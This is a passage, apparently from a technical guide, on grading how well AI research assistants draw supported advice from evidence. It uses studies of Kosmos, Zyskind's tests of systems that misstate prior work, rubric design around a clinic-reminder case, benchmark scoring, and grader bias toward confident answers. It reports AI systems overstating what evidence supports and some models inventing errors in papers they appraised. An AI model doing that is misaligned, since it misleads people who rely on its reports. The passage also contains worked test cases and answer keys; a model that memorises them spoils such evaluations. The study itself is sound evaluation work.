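One of the failures comes from a study of mice whose brains were protected from injury by cooling. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift" and interpreted it as an adaptation to cold that could help cell membranes keep working. The expert replied that a difference of one percentage point might be too small to preserve anything. The untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ from either group.

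Kosmos hedged this claim with "modest" and "could help", so a grader that looked only for cautious wording would have passed it even though the inference failed.

Mitchener and colleagues think the main cause is that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A model could make the same mistake with the clinic's reminders, whose effect was probably real but too small to cover their cost.

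*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an independent audit, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology by checking whether randomly chosen genes would do just as well. The audit shows how an impressive result can fail against a simple comparison.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps cells deal with damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, the opposite direction from the prediction, and 76% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, which overstates their evidence. "Unsupported" would be fairer, because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

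The second hypothesis was that two genes, CDO1 and OGT, might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Data from 16 cell lines supported CDO1, with a correlation of 0.70 that fewer than 1 in 200 random genes could match, but about a third of random genes did as well as OGT.

The third was a score based on 12 genes, meant to predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after radiotherapy. In 248 patients, a higher score was associated with a higher risk of relapse, and the score ranked patients better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores did. But 37% of the random scores were at least as strongly associated with risk. A doctor who saw only the association might think the 12 genes were special enough to guide treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the score mostly reflects how fast cells are dividing, which many sets of genes would reveal.

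The audit covered three hypotheses in one field and found one good lead, one failure and two results in between or worse. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate. The audit also reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, so even CDO1 needs testing on new cells.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares conclusions written by models and research agents with those of Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous summaries of medical evidence. For every system, at least 94% of the conclusions contained a claim that the review did not support. This is less serious than it sounds, because a long conclusion counts even if it has only one such claim, and a claim missing from the review may still be true. Contradictions are more serious, and between 55% and 75% of the deep research agents' conclusions contained at least one, depending on the agent and the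 test.

### Correct judgments that the answer obscures

Someone deciding whether to pursue a research project may ask an assistant whether anyone has already studied the question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic 40 such questions. The questions came from papers that appeared after the systems were trained and that a 2026 conference on language models had accepted as new. Zyskind kept those papers out of the search results, so the right answer was always that the question was still open.

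Each system answered twice, in separate sessions. The first request was worded as a researcher might put it, and the second required a yes or no based on the papers the system had found for its first answer.

GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 39 of the 40 questions to be open (98%), but said so plainly in its ordinary answers for only three of them (8%). For the other five systems, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 62 percentage points. The systems seldom claimed outright that the work had been done. More often, they conceded that the question was open but described earlier papers as having covered most of it. GPT-6 Sol began one ordinary answer with "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but in the separate session it answered no and put the chance of prior study at 30%.

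Some of this hedging could be reasonable, because a yes-or-no question leaves no room to say that earlier work covers much of the same material. But the systems also overstated what earlier papers had answered. In 43 cases they claimed that a cited paper nearly or fully answered the question, and an independent check found that 34 of these claims were false. When the same systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 false claims.

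A system that always answered "no" would score 100% on 40 open questions, so the judgments need a harder test. Zyskind built a second set by changing parts of questions that published papers had answered. This set mixed studied and open questions, and the systems' judgments were 89 to 99% accurate when the two groups were weighted equally. When checking papers, the systems rejected 120 of 138 false claims that a paper nearly answered a question and kept 230 of 245 true ones.

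The systems generally had no trouble giving a straight answer. When a question had been studied and the relevant paper was available, they said so plainly 88 to 100% of the time. Having a paper that comes close to answering the question seems to cause the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the systems still judged nearly all the questions open when assessing them separately.

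Greater capability alone is unlikely to fix overreach. Across 22 models reading the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps between their judgments and what they wrote (a correlation of 0.81).

Zyskind's remedy replaces the model's final write-up with a fixed template. The template gives the model's yes-or-no judgment, uses the model's check of the closest paper to state what that paper leaves unanswered, then lists the other papers as related work. With this template, Astra's answers stated plainly that the question was open in 38 of 40 cases (95%), up from three.

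The template prints the model's judgment whether it is right or wrong, so a right judgment almost guarantees a high score. When all systems read the same papers, Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 82% because it had misjudged the rest. A milder remedy, asking the model to begin with its judgment, raised the average share of plain answers across the six systems from 52% to only 63%. The opening sentence was usually right, but the paragraphs after it made the question sound partly answered again.

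Models did most of the grading in this study, and no human researcher made a decision based on the answers. Zyskind did ask other models to act as readers, but the template had mixed effects on their advice. Most of the questions also come from machine learning. Still, a gap of 90 points is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

### Knowledge or writing?

A developer has to improve a model's judgment if the model can't tell what its evidence supports, but if it can tell and still writes something else, the developer has to get that judgment into the report. Zyskind's results suggest that the problem is in the writing, at least for questions about earlier research, and so do those of Maida and colleagues. In their second prompt, they told GPT-5 to consider how strong each recommendation was without giving the strengths, so GPT-5 must have been able to recall them, look them up or infer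 them.

Two other results fit this account. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between whether a model already believes a claim and whether it strengthens that claim. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer. Where GPT-5 differed from the experts, it tended to be slightly stricter, while two Gemini 2.5 models were slightly more lenient. However, some models invented or distorted errors in the papers they appraised.

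In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5 on thousands of questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. The model identified the quality of the evidence correctly only 38.8% of the time. When the right answer was that there was no evidence either way, it gave that answer in only 37% of cases.

GPT-5 answered those questions without seeing the reviews, so some of the errors reflect missing information. When it was given the right abstract, its accuracy on the main yes, no or "no evidence" question rose from about 68% to an estimated 93%, though an abstract often states the conclusion. The reference answers, which a model wrote, were also imperfect. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of those they checked.

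One of Wang and Chen's examples doesn't fit either explanation neatly. They asked GPT-5 whether an operation that fixes the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms. GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but it still answered "yes" when the reference answer was "no evidence". It reported the relevant fact, but its conclusion didn't take that fact into account. Several of Kosmos's failed interpretations may be of this kind, but nobody has checked whether Kosmos would have rejected them if asked about them separately.

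Such a check shows a developer what a model will answer under a different prompt, which isn't necessarily what the model believes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) avoids this confusion by defining caution about causes purely by what an output contains, such as an admission that the evidence can't establish a cause, the specific reasons why not, and proposals for further tests.

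A developer can still learn a lot by questioning an assistant's advice in a fresh session. Suppose the assistant advises the café owner to open every Sunday of the year. The developer then gives it the same till records in a new session and asks whether eight summer Sundays can support that advice. If the answer is no, a better way of assembling the report might be enough. A template like Zyskind's won't correct the mistake if the answer is yes, and would only make the mistaken advice clearer.

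## Building the test cases and writing the rubric

A developer can check one piece of advice by questioning the model about it in a new session. Training a model or comparing several requires many test cases for which someone has already worked out what the evidence supports, and a rubric that lists what the grader should look for in each.

### The test case

The clinic's reminders make a good test case because the right answer follows from arithmetic. The designer gives the model the trial result, the costs of a reminder ($2) and a missed visit ($40), and the manager's question of whether to send reminders for all 10,000 appointments a year. The designer should list the manager's other options, such as finding a cheaper supplier or running another trial, for the grader but not for the model, since a good adviser would think of them unprompted.

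Supplying the findings makes errors easier to trace. If the model had to search for the trial, it might give bad advice only because it had found the wrong paper. Similarly, the experts who judged Kosmos's interpretations assumed that its results were correct. A developer still needs some cases in which the assistant both finds the evidence and draws the implications, because real users rarely supply tidy findings.

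A model that advised against everything would get this case right, so the designer also needs versions with other answers.

| Version of the case | Warranted answer |
|---|---|
| As above | Don't send reminders to everyone. The clinic would lose about 40 cents per appointment. |
| A reminder costs 10 cents | Send them. The clinic would gain about $1.50 per appointment. |
| The case omits the cost of a missed visit | Find out that cost first. Reminders pay for themselves if it is above $50. |
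| A missed visit costs $90. There was no trial, but attendance rose from 70% to 74% after the clinic introduced reminders and evening appointments in the same month | Make no recommendation for or against reminders yet. They gain the clinic $1.60 per appointment if they caused the whole rise, and lose it $2 if they caused none of it. |

The last version uses $90 a missed visit because at $40, reminders would lose money even if they had caused the whole rise, and the manager could probably drop them without a better study. At $90, the answer depends on what caused the rise, which these data can't show. A helpful answer can still suggest sending reminders to a random half of patients for a few months to find out.

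When the case omits a cost, asking for it is reasonable, but in most tests nobody replies. The criteria should therefore accept either a question about the cost or the $50 threshold. The threshold is the better answer because the manager can use it immediately.

Designers can also include details that tempt the assistant into a mistake. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes tasks with "cognitive traps". An expert with more than 15 years in management consulting vetted them before marking began. In the clinic's case, the designer could include a line from the supplier's brochure that calls the trial result "a significant improvement".

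Invented cases are easy to mark but may not resemble what people ask. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tests) from Perplexity, is based on real requests. Perplexity's researchers sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, choosing ones that seemed to have left users dissatisfied. A language model then removed personal details and added context, such as a likely profession for the user. For example, it turned a string of keywords about three cameras into a question from a fashion photographer in New York who is moving to a larger camera format.

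The rewritten question includes a decision-maker and a set of options, but the photographer's profession alone isn't enough to tell how much they would lose by choosing badly. Another rewritten task calls for "three practical implications" for a sales rep who sells to manufacturers in Saudi Arabia. A model has to produce three even if the evidence supports only one, so "up to three" would be safer wording.

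The researchers also kept only tasks for which several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. This makes marking more reliable, but it could exclude decisions that depend on the reader's values. A designer can keep such decisions by asking the experts to agree on a conditional answer. For instance, they might agree that reminders are worth sending if the manager values a patient being seen on time at $10 or more, without agreeing on whether she should value it that much.

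### Presence criteria and support criteria

An answer meets a presence criterion, such as "Names an action for the manager," if it contains a certain element, whether or not that element is justified. An answer meets a support criterion only if a claim or recommendation follows from the evidence, as in "The recommended action has a better expected result than the alternatives at the stated costs."

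Some existing scales for actionability check only whether certain features are present. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) for judging leaflets and videos. To rate actionability, reviewers check, for instance, whether the material identifies at least one action, addresses the reader directly and breaks the action into explicit steps. They don't rate whether the action would help the patient. That is reasonable for a leaflet if doctors have already checked its medical content, but nobody has checked a research assistant's advice in this way.

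RevUtil, a dataset of peer review comments on scientific papers, has separate scores for how actionable a comment is and how well the reviewer backs it up ("verifiability"). A comment consisting only of "add a control group" would score high on actionability and low on verifiability. RevUtil's "grounding" score measures how precisely a comment refers to a part of the paper, not whether evidence supports it.

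Separate scores don't help much if a developer adds them up. Suppose an answer can earn 5 points for naming an action and 5 for conclusions that follow from the evidence. "Introduce reminders for all patients this month" would earn 5 out of 10, and a model could earn those points every time without looking at the evidence.

A rubric can avoid rewarding overreaching advice by giving credit for an action only when the evidence supports it. Let *a* be 1 if the answer names an action and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if its conclusions follow from the evidence and 0 if not. Adding the two criteria gives 5*a* + 5*s*, so unsupported advice still earns 5. A paired score could be 4*s* + 6*as*, which gives unsupported advice 0, a correct analysis without advice 4, and supported advice 10. "Find out what a missed visit costs you" has to count as an action, or a model would lose points for rightly holding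 back.

The table applies this to the first version of the clinic case. Answers gain points on the first five criteria and lose them on the last three.

| What it checks | Bad wording | Good wording |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Makes a clear recommendation | Advises against sending reminders to everyone at $2 each |
| Calculation | Considers costs | Says that a rollout would lose about $0.40 per appointment, or $4,000 a year |
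| Conditions | Says when the advice would change | Gives at least one correct break-even point (an effect of 5 points, a missed-visit cost of $50 or a reminder price of $1.60) |
| Uncertainty | Expresses uncertainty | Says that reminders could still save money at today's price, but probably wouldn't |
| Next step | Names an action, an actor and a time | Proposes a step that the numbers support, such as seeking a price below $1.60. Counts only if the answer also advises against the rollout |
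| Scope (penalty) | Overgeneralises | Applies the result to other visits, such as scans, without saying that reminders might work differently there |
| Reasoning (penalty) | Makes unsupported claims | Recommends a rollout because attendance rose, without comparing the gain with the cost |
| Further research (penalty) | Fails to recommend further research | Recommends another trial without comparing its cost with what the clinic could gain from it (at most about $1,600 a year) |

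We can score the three write-ups of the trial using the bad wording, with one point for each of the first five criteria. The overreaching advice earns two points, one for being clear and one for naming an action, an actor and a time. The bare findings earn only one, for including an interval, so a correct statement of the facts scores lower than advice that would cost the clinic money. The warranted implication earns four, losing a point because it sets no deadline.

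With the good wording, the warranted implication earns all five points and the others earn none. The overreaching advice also loses a point for its reasoning.

The good wordings contain the answers, so the grader doesn't need to know any decision theory. But a mistake by the designer affects every score, so a second person should solve the case before seeing the rubric. Each version of the case also needs its own criteria. If a reminder costs 10 cents, for example, an answer that advised against a rollout would be wrong.

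### How existing benchmarks score advice

Sharma and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each of their 101 tasks. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same 101 items to every report. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from investigative articles by experts. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives models tables of business data and compares the models' conclusions with a list of reference insights.

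The table compares these four benchmarks with Perplexity's. None has a separate category for unsupported recommendations, though most have a broader one that could cover them.

| Benchmark | Size | Share on implications or advice | Penalty for unsupported advice | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 101 tasks, 2,593 criteria | No category for advice; 16% on synthesis | Possible in individual tasks | 67.7% (2025) |
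| DEER | 50 tasks, 101 shared items | About 5% of the overall score | Lower marks for leaps in logic | 6.6 out of 10 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 tasks, 9,430 criteria | No category for advice; analysis has its own score | None as such | 62.0% (2026) |
| DRACO | 100 tasks, 3,934 criteria | At most 22%, the share on analysis | Mainly for dangerous advice | 70.5% (February 2026) |
| InsightEval | 100 tables, 1,000 reference insights | At least 10% recommend actions | Only if it doesn't resemble a reference insight | 0.59 out of 1 (2025) |

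Han and colleagues come closest to scoring both usefulness and support. Under "Helpfulness", a grader scores whether the information is specific, practical and actionable. Under "Reasoning", it scores whether claims follow from the facts and arguments without leaps. Another item covers the side effects of whatever the report proposes. But Helpfulness and Reasoning are averaged separately and make up about 5% and 7% of the total, so a report can make up for poor reasoning by being more actionable. A separate step checks claims against sources, but it skips statements classed as the author's opinion, which could include recommendations.

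The deep research systems tested scored between 4.2 and 4.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request, compared with 7.1 to 7.5 for format and style. They did particularly badly at stating what a report covers and what it assumes, which are the conditions an implication depends on. However, many of the tasks have no decision-maker. One task is to report on when a certain algorithm converges, and it is hard to say what actionable advice would look like there.

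Li and colleagues score analysis separately from recall, so a developer can see whether a system has only collected facts. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes the overall score as the average share of criteria that a report meets. An extra recommendation that no criterion mentions therefore does not lower the score, however weak its support.

In January 2026, the best systems met fewer than half of these criteria. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since reported a score of 61.95% for their system, DuMate-DeepResearch. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is 56.1%, but the leaderboard uses a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

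Sharma and colleagues illustrate one of their categories with a request to compare two things and recommend one. A good answer compares the two on relevant traits and "makes a clear recommendation". The second criterion checks only that a recommendation is present, so an answer could meet it by recommending the worse option. Their weights include penalties of −2 and −3 for significant errors such as faulty logic or poor advice, but an answer loses points for unsupported advice only if the person who wrote the task thought to penalize it.

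Longer reports also scored somewhat higher on the benchmark, with correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.25 for OpenAI's agent. One would expect this if many criteria check whether a report mentions something, because a longer report has more chances to mention it. Longer reports may also contain more useful information, and the correlations can't separate the two explanations.

*DRACO* has the harshest penalties. About 11% of its criteria are negative, and a report can lose 500 points for a dangerous medical recommendation, while no single criterion earns more than 20. One such recommendation would cancel most or all of a report's points (scores can't go below zero). Penalties outside medicine are usually between 10 and 25 points. Perplexity's researchers give "includes unsupported claims" as an example of a negative criterion, but the largest penalties are for harm, so a report that recommends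 the wrong camera on weak evidence is unlikely to receive one.

Perplexity's system scored highest at 70.5%, ahead of Gemini at 59.0% and OpenAI's best entry at 52.1%. Perplexity built the benchmark from its own users' requests, so the benchmark may favour its product. But the researchers sent a rubric back for revision whenever Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it, which would have worked against the company.

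### When the reference answer overreaches

Zhu and colleagues classify insights that recommend actions as "prescriptive". Each table's ten reference insights include at least one of these. A grader scores how closely each of the model's insights matches the nearest reference insight, and how closely each reference insight matches the nearest one from the model. The final score combines the two averages.

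This method assumes that the reference insights are sound. In one example, an IT department has one manager with 76 people reporting to him and another with 25. The reference answer recommends several measures, including creating more management positions, training future leaders and automating administrative work. The headcounts are a good reason to look at how the department divides its staff, but they can't show whether automation would help.

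The agent in this example suggested rebalancing the workload and little else. It matched nine of the ten reference insights and missed only that list of measures. A model trained on this score would learn to recommend more than the headcounts support. This is only one example, but the same could happen wherever the reference advice goes beyond the data.

Nearly all the agents scored highest on prescriptive, evaluative and exploratory insights. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents are good at practical recommendations. But advice such as "review the workload" is generic management advice, so agents may score well without using much of the data. A developer could easily test this by giving an agent the goal and the column names without the data, and seeing how far its score for recommendations fell.

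### Who should write the criteria

Expert-written criteria take a lot of time. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours on 101 tasks, or about 28 hours each, including the time to write the tasks. By "expert" they mean someone with a strong technical background who is good at designing tasks, not necessarily a specialist in the subject.

Models can do much of the work and save experts time. Li and colleagues used a model to extract criteria from the articles and had experts review the results, which took just over three hours per task. Perplexity's experts drafted each rubric with a model's help in 45 to 60 minutes, before several rounds of review. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automated the process and produced 44,102 criteria for 144 cases, about 306 per case. These criteria use relations between topics in Wikipedia to measure how much of a subject a report covers.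 A model can write any number of such criteria, but it is much harder to automate a criterion for whether the clinic should send reminders, because the model has to solve the case correctly to write it.

When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase their grading criteria, automatic graders agreed less with people about whether answers met the criteria. Agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding short examples to the criteria by hand raised agreement by one to three points out of 100. The experiment tested a model's rewriting of good criteria, so a model that wrote its own from scratch might do better or worse.

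Human reviewers also miss errors. One of Zhu and colleagues' cases has two contradictory reference insights for the same table, even though people had checked both. In one, an employee reported far more IT problems than his colleagues, and in the other, every employee reported exactly 125. For test cases about advice, it would help to have the reviewer solve the case independently instead of reading the model's solution and deciding whether it looks right.

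### General or case-specific, yes-or-no or graded

General criteria let a developer compare performance across tasks. If a model scores badly for reasoning on 40 of 50 reports, the developer knows to work on its reasoning. But with a general criterion such as "the advice follows from the evidence", the grader has to figure out what the evidence supports for each report.

Han and colleagues grade every report on the same 101 items, and an expert adds guidance for each task on what a good report must contain. Removing either part made the grader agree less with human experts. The same approach would work for grading advice. The general criterion could be "recommends the option with the best expected result at the stated costs", and the guidance for the clinic would identify that option and include the 40-cent loss.

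*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that a model trained to write a rubric for each question provided a better training signal than either general criteria written by people or criteria written by GPT-5. However, success was measured by a score on another benchmark. Human preferences are also an uncertain guide to how well a recommendation is supported, because people may prefer a confident recommendation to a conditional one with better support.

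The designer must also decide whether the grader may award partial credit. Sharma and colleagues found that automatic graders agreed with people much more when verdicts were yes-or-no (0.72 to 0.76) than when "partially satisfied" was also allowed (0.53 to 0.57). Some of this gap arises because three options allow more ways to disagree than two. Yes-or-no grading also lowered the scores, in Gemini's case from 67.7% to 61.5%, because answers that partly met a criterion got no credit.

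For advice, splitting a criterion is usually better than awarding half marks, because half marks don't show which part of the answer was wrong. For example, an answer that advises against reminders "because patients find them annoying" reaches the right conclusion for a reason the trial didn't examine. With separate criteria for the advice and the calculation, the developer can see that the answer got the advice right but failed on the calculation.

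### Good answers that nobody foresaw

A common objection to fixed criteria is that they give no credit to good answers the designer didn't think of. Suppose a model suggests sending reminders only to patients who often miss appointments. If reminders raised attendance among those patients by 10 percentage points, each reminder would bring in $4 and cost $2. The suggestion is sensible, though the clinic would have to test it first because the trial didn't report results for those patients separately. A criterion that accepted only a lower price or a better estimate of costs would give it no credit.

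In the IT department example, the agent noticed that about 2% of the department's staff had no assigned manager, and that the manager with 76 people was responsible for staff in 23 locations. Both points counted against the agent because neither matched a reference insight, although the manager of such a department might well want to know them.

Zhu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Three models review each insight that doesn't match any reference, and it earns credit if at least two judge it correct. This raised every agent's score, by up to 13%. But the reviewing models receive the goal, a summary of the table's columns and earlier insights, not the full table. They can judge whether an insight is plausible but often can't verify that it is true, so the check is weakest against advice that sounds right but lacks support.

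A designer can instead use open wording, as the clinic's rubric does with "a step that the numbers support, such as…". People can also review a sample of the unexpected advice, add the sound suggestions to the rubric, and have the grader mark all the answers again. That works for a benchmark of 100 cases, but a model in training produces too many answers for people to keep up with. Training therefore has to rely mostly on open wording, and the score depends on whether the grader can tell a suggestion that the numbers support from one that only sounds plausible.

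## Choosing and checking the grader

Before relying on a grader's scores, a developer needs to know whether the grader can tell supported advice from advice that only sounds plausible. Developers usually test this by having experts grade some of the same answers and comparing their grades with the grader's. They also need to compare the experts' grades with each other, because nobody can expect a model to agree with the experts more than they agree among themselves.

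### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the experts match. If experts find that 10 of 100 recommendations overreach, a grader that approves all 100 has 90% raw agreement but misses every case of overreach.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a second grader flags four recommendations and is right about two. It matches the experts on 90 of the 100 verdicts (2 flags and 88 approvals). If it had assigned its four flags at random, it would have matched the experts on 86.8% of verdicts on average (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.96). Its kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) ÷ (1 − 0.868) = 0.24.

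Macro-F1 is calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are right (2 of 4), and recall is the share of real cases it flags (2 of 10). F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.29 for overreach and 0.95 for approvals. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.62, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one.

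The table adds a third grader, which flags 16 recommendations and is right about eight.

| Grader | Overreach caught | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Flags four | 2 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 90% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Flags sixteen | 8 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 90% | 0.56 | 0.78 |

All three have the same raw agreement, but only the last would be much use for catching overreach. Kappa and macro-F1 show the difference, but the counts of cases caught and false alarms show it more plainly, so a developer should ask for those counts first.

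### Agreement on research reports

Sharma and colleagues tested their rubrics by comparing three models' verdicts on 303 reports with those of nine annotators. Agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with half marks. A grader that guessed at random, in the right proportions, would score 0.5 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three. The yes-or-no graders were therefore about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the graders with half marks were about a third of the way, so yes-or-no grading is still better, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

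These figures pool all the criteria. A model could be good at checking whether a report covers five areas of society but bad at checking whether its recommendation follows from its findings.

Han and colleagues had two experts score each of 45 reports for overall quality. They checked how often five model graders put two reports on the same task in the same order as the experts. When the models gave only an overall impression, they agreed with the experts on 68% of pairs. Scoring under five broad headings raised this to 77%, and scoring on the full list of detailed items gave 76%. Adding an expert's notes on what each report should contain raised agreement to 84%.

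The two experts agreed with each other on only 79% of pairs, but Han and colleagues compared the models with the average of the experts' scores, which is a steadier target than one person's score. With only 45 pairs as well, the results don't show that the models are better judges than experts. A bigger limitation for advice is that the experts gave each report a single overall score. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models were right about the rubric item that matters most here, which is whether every claim follows from the evidence without logical leaps.

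*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that when models judged research reports, their most common error was applying standards that differed from the rubric. It also found that scoring reports one at a time often produced ties or the wrong order when quality clearly differed. Side-by-side comparison is therefore a better way to choose between two reports, though it can't show whether the chosen report's advice is supported.

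### Checking claims against their sources

Han and colleagues also built a system that checks a report's individual claims, including those without a citation. It works in six steps.

1. A model numbers the report's sentences and splits them into separate claims. It handles 20 sentences at a time, with the whole report as context.
2. The model sorts the claims into six types. Type A has its own citation. Types B and C have none, but depend on a cited sentence in the same section (B) or an earlier one (C). Type D only recaps the report. Type E needs no citation, because it is common knowledge or the author's opinion, for example. Type F needs a source but has none.
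3. For types B and C, the system finds the sentence that the claim depends on and borrows its citation.
4. It opens the cited page and selects the passages most relevant to the claim.
5. The model decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or contain too little information.
6. The system turns the verdicts into scores, such as the share of checkable claims that their sources support.

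Only 62.5% of the checkable claims (types A to C) had their own citation. Borrowing citations raised the share that the system could check to about 91%.

To test the fifth step, two people independently judged 100 claims, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80. Of the 87 claims with a usable verdict, 82 were supported and five were not. The automatic checker classified about 77% of these 87 correctly, while labeling every claim supported would have been correct for about 94%. The checker made 20 errors, and since only five claims were unsupported, it must have wrongly rejected at least 15 supported ones. Five cases are too few to measure how well a checker detects unsupported claims, so Han and colleagues made more by negating true claims or changing their numbers. On the set with these altered claims, the checker was correct 88.5% of the time.

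A system like this can check the facts behind a recommendation, but usually not the recommendation itself. In the clinic example, the model might class the advice "Don't send reminders to everyone" as the author's opinion. The system would then never check it, but would still count it as valid information, which raises the report's score. If the model instead links the advice to the cited trial, the checker will probably mark it as unsupported, because the trial reports attendance but not the clinic's costs. Bad advice could pass, though, if a report recommends reminders for everyone and cites the supplier's brochure, which supports the claim.

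To judge the advice, a grader has to check whether the facts support the action. The 4-point rise comes from the trial, and the $2 and $40 come from the manager. A program can confirm that 0.04 × $40 is $1.60, so the grader only has to decide whether the advice follows from $1.60 being less than $2. Wu and colleagues' checker does part of this. It has to preserve a claim's conditions and qualifications, treat a source that backs only one part of the claim as partial support, and state what the result makes more or less justified.

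The grader also needs the material the assistant worked from. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving a judge the original article made it more precise at finding errors in a news summary. Placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A model answer in a rubric could have the same effect, so developers should test the grader with and without the model answer.

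### How graders respond to hedging

A grader that marks down cautious wording would push a model towards firmer advice even if the rubric were sound. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an early test for this, a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers added hedges such as "I'm not sure" or emphatic phrases such as "very confidently" to answers, without changing whether the answers were correct. In 2,000 cases, five models judged whether a single answer was correct, given a reference answer. In another 823, they chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction.

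On the single answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% in emphatic wording and 73.7% with hedges. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, dropped from 95.0% to 47.8% when the answers were hedged. Most of the judges favored plain wording over emphatic wording, and emphatic wording over hedges. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, accepting slightly more of the same answers when they were hedged (88.5%, up from 86.5%).

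The effect was smaller when judges chose between two responses. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% when only the correct response was hedged. Hedges barely affected people, whose accuracy on 100 single answers was 87.3% with plain wording and 87.0% with hedges.

All of these judges are old. The hedges were also mostly unnecessary, as in "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." A grader could reasonably take off a mark for the hedge, but not call the answer wrong.

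More recent tests still show that graders prefer confident-sounding responses, though the strength of this preference varies greatly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, rewrote pairs of responses so that the worse one sounded more assertive and the better one less so. This reversed 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 9 to 12% of those from three other general-purpose models. For Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to grade, it reversed 68.4%.

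Zhou and colleagues also made the worse response more concrete by adding numbers and technical terms. This reversed 1.7% of Claude's correct verdicts and 68.6% of Prometheus's, which suggests that some graders would reward advice just for being specific. Some reversals are noise, since across all the biases tested, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong but 291 went from wrong to right. A grader's accuracy on ordinary pairs was also a poor guide to how well it resisted these biases. Two graders were both about 83% accurate, but the rewrites reversed 11% of one's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

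*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing justified hedges. It studied five reward models, which give each answer a single score for use in training. Ideally, such a model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

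Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. They found the pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones and subtracted it. The models then preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on the rest, which is roughly what a developer would want.

For other kinds of task, results conflict on whether model graders score hedged answers lower. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models grading job-interview answers gave hedged answers an average score of 2.61 and confident answers 3.28. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested questions about images, responses that GPT-4V rated higher contained 1.48 times as many hedges as responses of similar length that it rated lower.

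That comparison is hard to interpret because the responses also differed in content. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so even an unbiased grader would give hedged answers lower marks on average. A fair test has to keep the content the same.

There is less evidence on how people respond to justified hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to an AI partner's wrong statements. People's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements did not change significantly. When the AI chose where to hedge, neither rate changed significantly. This suggests people can make good use of well-placed hedges, but the study measured whether people accepted statements, not how they would grade them.

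None of these studies tests the caution that matters most for advice, such as telling the clinic to hold off because evening appointments might explain the rise in attendance, so a developer has to test that directly.

### Testing the grader before using it

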